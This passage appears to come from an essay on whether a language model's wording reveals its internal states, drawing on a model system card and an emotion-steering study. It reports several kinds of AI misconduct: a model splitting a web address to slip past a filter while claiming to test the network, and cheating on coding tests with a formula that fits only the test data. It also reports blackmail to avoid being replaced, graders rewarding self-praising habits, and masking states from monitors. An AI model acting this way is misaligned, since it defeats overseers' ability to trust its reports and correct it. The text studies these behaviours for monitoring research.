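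In other cases, Mythos 5 gave no reason for something it did. It ended an exhaustive search of a knowledge base after one query, and the tool's descriptions referred to a token budget that was almost used up, when in fact 2.43 million tokens remained. During a long session improving a program, the descriptions at several decision points referred to tiredness, including "I'm tired, risk of errors increases", but Mythos 5 never mentioned tiredness in its text.

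These descriptions need the same caution as the model's own statements, because the tool's output is also fluent text from a trained network. Anthropic warns that the tool can hallucinate. People very often give tiredness as a reason for stopping work, just as they often explain a sum by saying they carried the 1. Even an accurate description shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is acting on that concept.

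The web address example doesn't depend much on the tool, because the command itself is evidence of what the model was doing. Splitting an address into pieces is an odd way to test whether a network works, but an obvious way to get past a filter. The claim about tiredness has no such support. Anthropic also chose these examples from transcripts its probes had already flagged, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

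Mythos 5 sometimes writes about being tested. In one evaluation, a hospital system was about to dispense ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner. In its trace, the model called this "a classic agentic safety test" and discussed what the correct behaviour would be.

There is no agreed way to detect whether a model is aware of being evaluated, so it is hard to say how often this awareness goes unmentioned. Anthropic measured it using probes, using the autoencoder and by asking the model afterwards, and the three measures were only weakly correlated. When one of them detects awareness but the transcript doesn't mention a test, the measure could be wrong.

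### Desperation in calm prose

Steering avoids part of this problem, because the experimenters change the internal state themselves. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used steering to study Claude Sonnet 4.5, without claiming that the model feels anything. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 stories about characters experiencing it. They then used the activations on these stories to compute a direction for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm".

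They then gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. In one, it had to write a general function for adding up a list of numbers, but the time limit was about a fifth of what Python's built-in function needs for the longest list. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, though, so a model could pass by using a formula:

sum = (n / 2) × (first number + last number)

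Here n is the length of the list. The formula gives wrong answers for most other lists, so using it is cheating. Without steering, the model cheated on this task 30 per cent of the time. Adding a moderate amount of the "desperate" direction raised this to 100 per cent, and subtracting the same amount reduced it to zero. Across all seven tasks, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the direction was strongly subtracted and about 70 per cent of the time when it was strongly added. Subtracting "calm" also increased cheating, to about 65 per cent.

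The two kinds of steering affected the prose differently. With "calm" subtracted, the model wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. With "desperate" added, it proposed a closer look at the tests, noticed the pattern and wrote a program that checked only ten numbers in the list before applying the formula. Sofroniew and colleagues saw no clear sign of emotion in the second transcript. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes the reasoning in such cases as "composed and methodical".

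In the calm transcript, the model openly and accurately described its plan to use the formula, and a programmer who read it would have spotted the problem. But the text showed no sign of the state that had made cheating more likely.

Desperation does sometimes show in the text. In another test, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail 22 per cent of the time. Adding the "desperate" direction raised the figure to 72 per cent and made the reasoning frantic, with lines such as "It's my only chance to survive." The same direction produced calm prose in the earlier test, where the problem was a slow computer program, perhaps because the model expresses desperation only where a character in a story would.

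The researchers also judged the prose to be calm by reading transcripts, without counting words across many steered and unsteered attempts. Sun and colleagues' classifier could identify models from differences in ordinary words that most readers would miss, so a classifier might find similar traces of desperation in the steered prose. Steering is also artificial, and a model that became "desperate" through repeated failure might write differently from one to which researchers had added the direction.

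### False statements and informative habits

These cases are a problem for anyone who takes a model's account of itself literally. But someone who finds model idioms revealing could reply that a habit of wording might be a reliable sign of an internal state whatever the words mean, just as a trembling voice can reveal a speaker's nerves even while they say they feel fine.

This reply is correct in principle. A false statement can still be informative about a model's state, because that depends on how often the statement occurs with and without the state. Haiku's claim to have used a calculator is always false, because the model had no calculator, but if Haiku made the claim mostly when it was guessing, the claim would be a useful sign of a guess. Lindsey and colleagues give only one example, so we don't know whether it is.

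The Mythos 5 system card has better evidence that habits of wording can be informative. Anthropic had noticed that during training on coding tasks, an earlier version of the model sometimes appeared to represent how it would be graded. For each transcript, the researchers took activations from 50 random tokens, used the autoencoder to translate them into descriptions, and had Claude judge whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. Such awareness was more common in tasks graded by another model whose scoring seemed easy to exploit.

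The researchers then computed directions for grader awareness by comparing short prompts, such as "The Assistant is writing code:" and a version that added that the code would be graded. They steered the model away from awareness, weakly enough that the quality of its output hardly changed. Three habits became less common in the text it wrote for users:

- It less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls.
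- It did less "virtue signaling", Anthropic's term for drawing attention to its own good conduct.
- It less often declared that it had followed the user's instructions.

The scores for the model's behaviour also fell, which suggests that graders had been rewarding these habits. This comes close to supporting the reply, because the habits depended partly on an internal state, even though the sentences may often have been true. For example, a decision that the model flagged as a judgment call may well have been one.

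However, the state concerned grading, not the programming problem. The researchers found that steering mainly changed how the model presented its work rather than the substance of its solutions, although they didn't measure the effect on substance. If they are right, a phrase like "this was a judgment call" can be a sign of something inside the network without revealing how the network fixed the bug. That would support the weaker claim that style is informative, but not the claim that it reveals the computation.

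The habits are also an imperfect sign of grader awareness. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common but grader awareness fell only modestly, so other features of the prompts must also affect the habits. Awareness was low in transcripts of Anthropic's own staff using the model, so a user who sees one of these habits in an ordinary session can't conclude much about what the model represents at that moment. The experiments also used a version of the model that differs in important ways from the final Mythos 5.

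The system card also describes a monitoring program that searched the model's reasoning traces for references to guidelines or instructions that weren't in the task. It flagged far fewer transcripts than the autoencoder did, but both rates rose during training, mainly in the tasks that were easy to exploit. An invented instruction may therefore be a sign that the model represents a grader. The two rates might also have risen together by coincidence, since many things change during training.

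The addition case hardly counts against the weaker claim, because it involves one explanation of one sum. If Haiku wrote "carried the 1" equally often whichever way it added, that would count against the claim, because we couldn't infer the method from the phrase.

The transcript in which a desperate model writes calmly counts against the view that wording reveals reasoning. The researchers changed an internal state, and the model's behaviour changed a great deal with no visible sign in its prose. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to monitor models by watching for agitated language. But it shows only that the sign can be missing, not that it is misleading when it appears.

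Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain state occurs in 50 of 1,000 sessions, and that the model writes "WAIT WAIT WAIT" in 15 of those 50 and in 19 of the other 950. The phrase is missing from most of the sessions in which the state occurs, but its presence makes the state much more likely. The state occurs in 15 of the 34 sessions with the phrase, or 44 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of all sessions. The absence of the phrase only lowers the probability of the state from 5 to 3.6 per cent.

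Now suppose that the phrase appears in 285 of the other 950 sessions instead of 19. It would then occur in 30 per cent of sessions whether or not the state was present, and a reader who took it as a sign of the state would be wrong in 95 per cent of the sessions containing it. This second kind of failure would refute the weaker claim, and showing it requires counting how often the phrase occurs when the state is absent.

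By this standard, the wording is missing in two cases: the silence about tiredness and the hidden use of a finished solution. The content of Mythos 5's remark about checking the network is misleading, but nobody has counted how often the model writes such remarks when it really is checking a network. If the remarks were more common before attempts to evade a filter, they would be a useful warning.

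Sofroniew and colleagues also report examples in which agitated wording and activations agree. When they searched transcripts from the model's training, directions such as "unsettled" and "hysterical" were active where the model repeatedly checked its answer, using phrases such as "Wait wait wait." But they found these passages by looking for high activations, and the directions came from emotional stories, so the directions may simply respond to emotional language. A better test would be whether "unsettled" is as active when the model keeps rechecking an answer in neutral prose.

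Training could also weaken a link between wording and an internal state. Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotions might leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to mask them. If developers penalised "WAIT WAIT WAIT" because users found it annoying, the phrase could disappear while the cheating continued.
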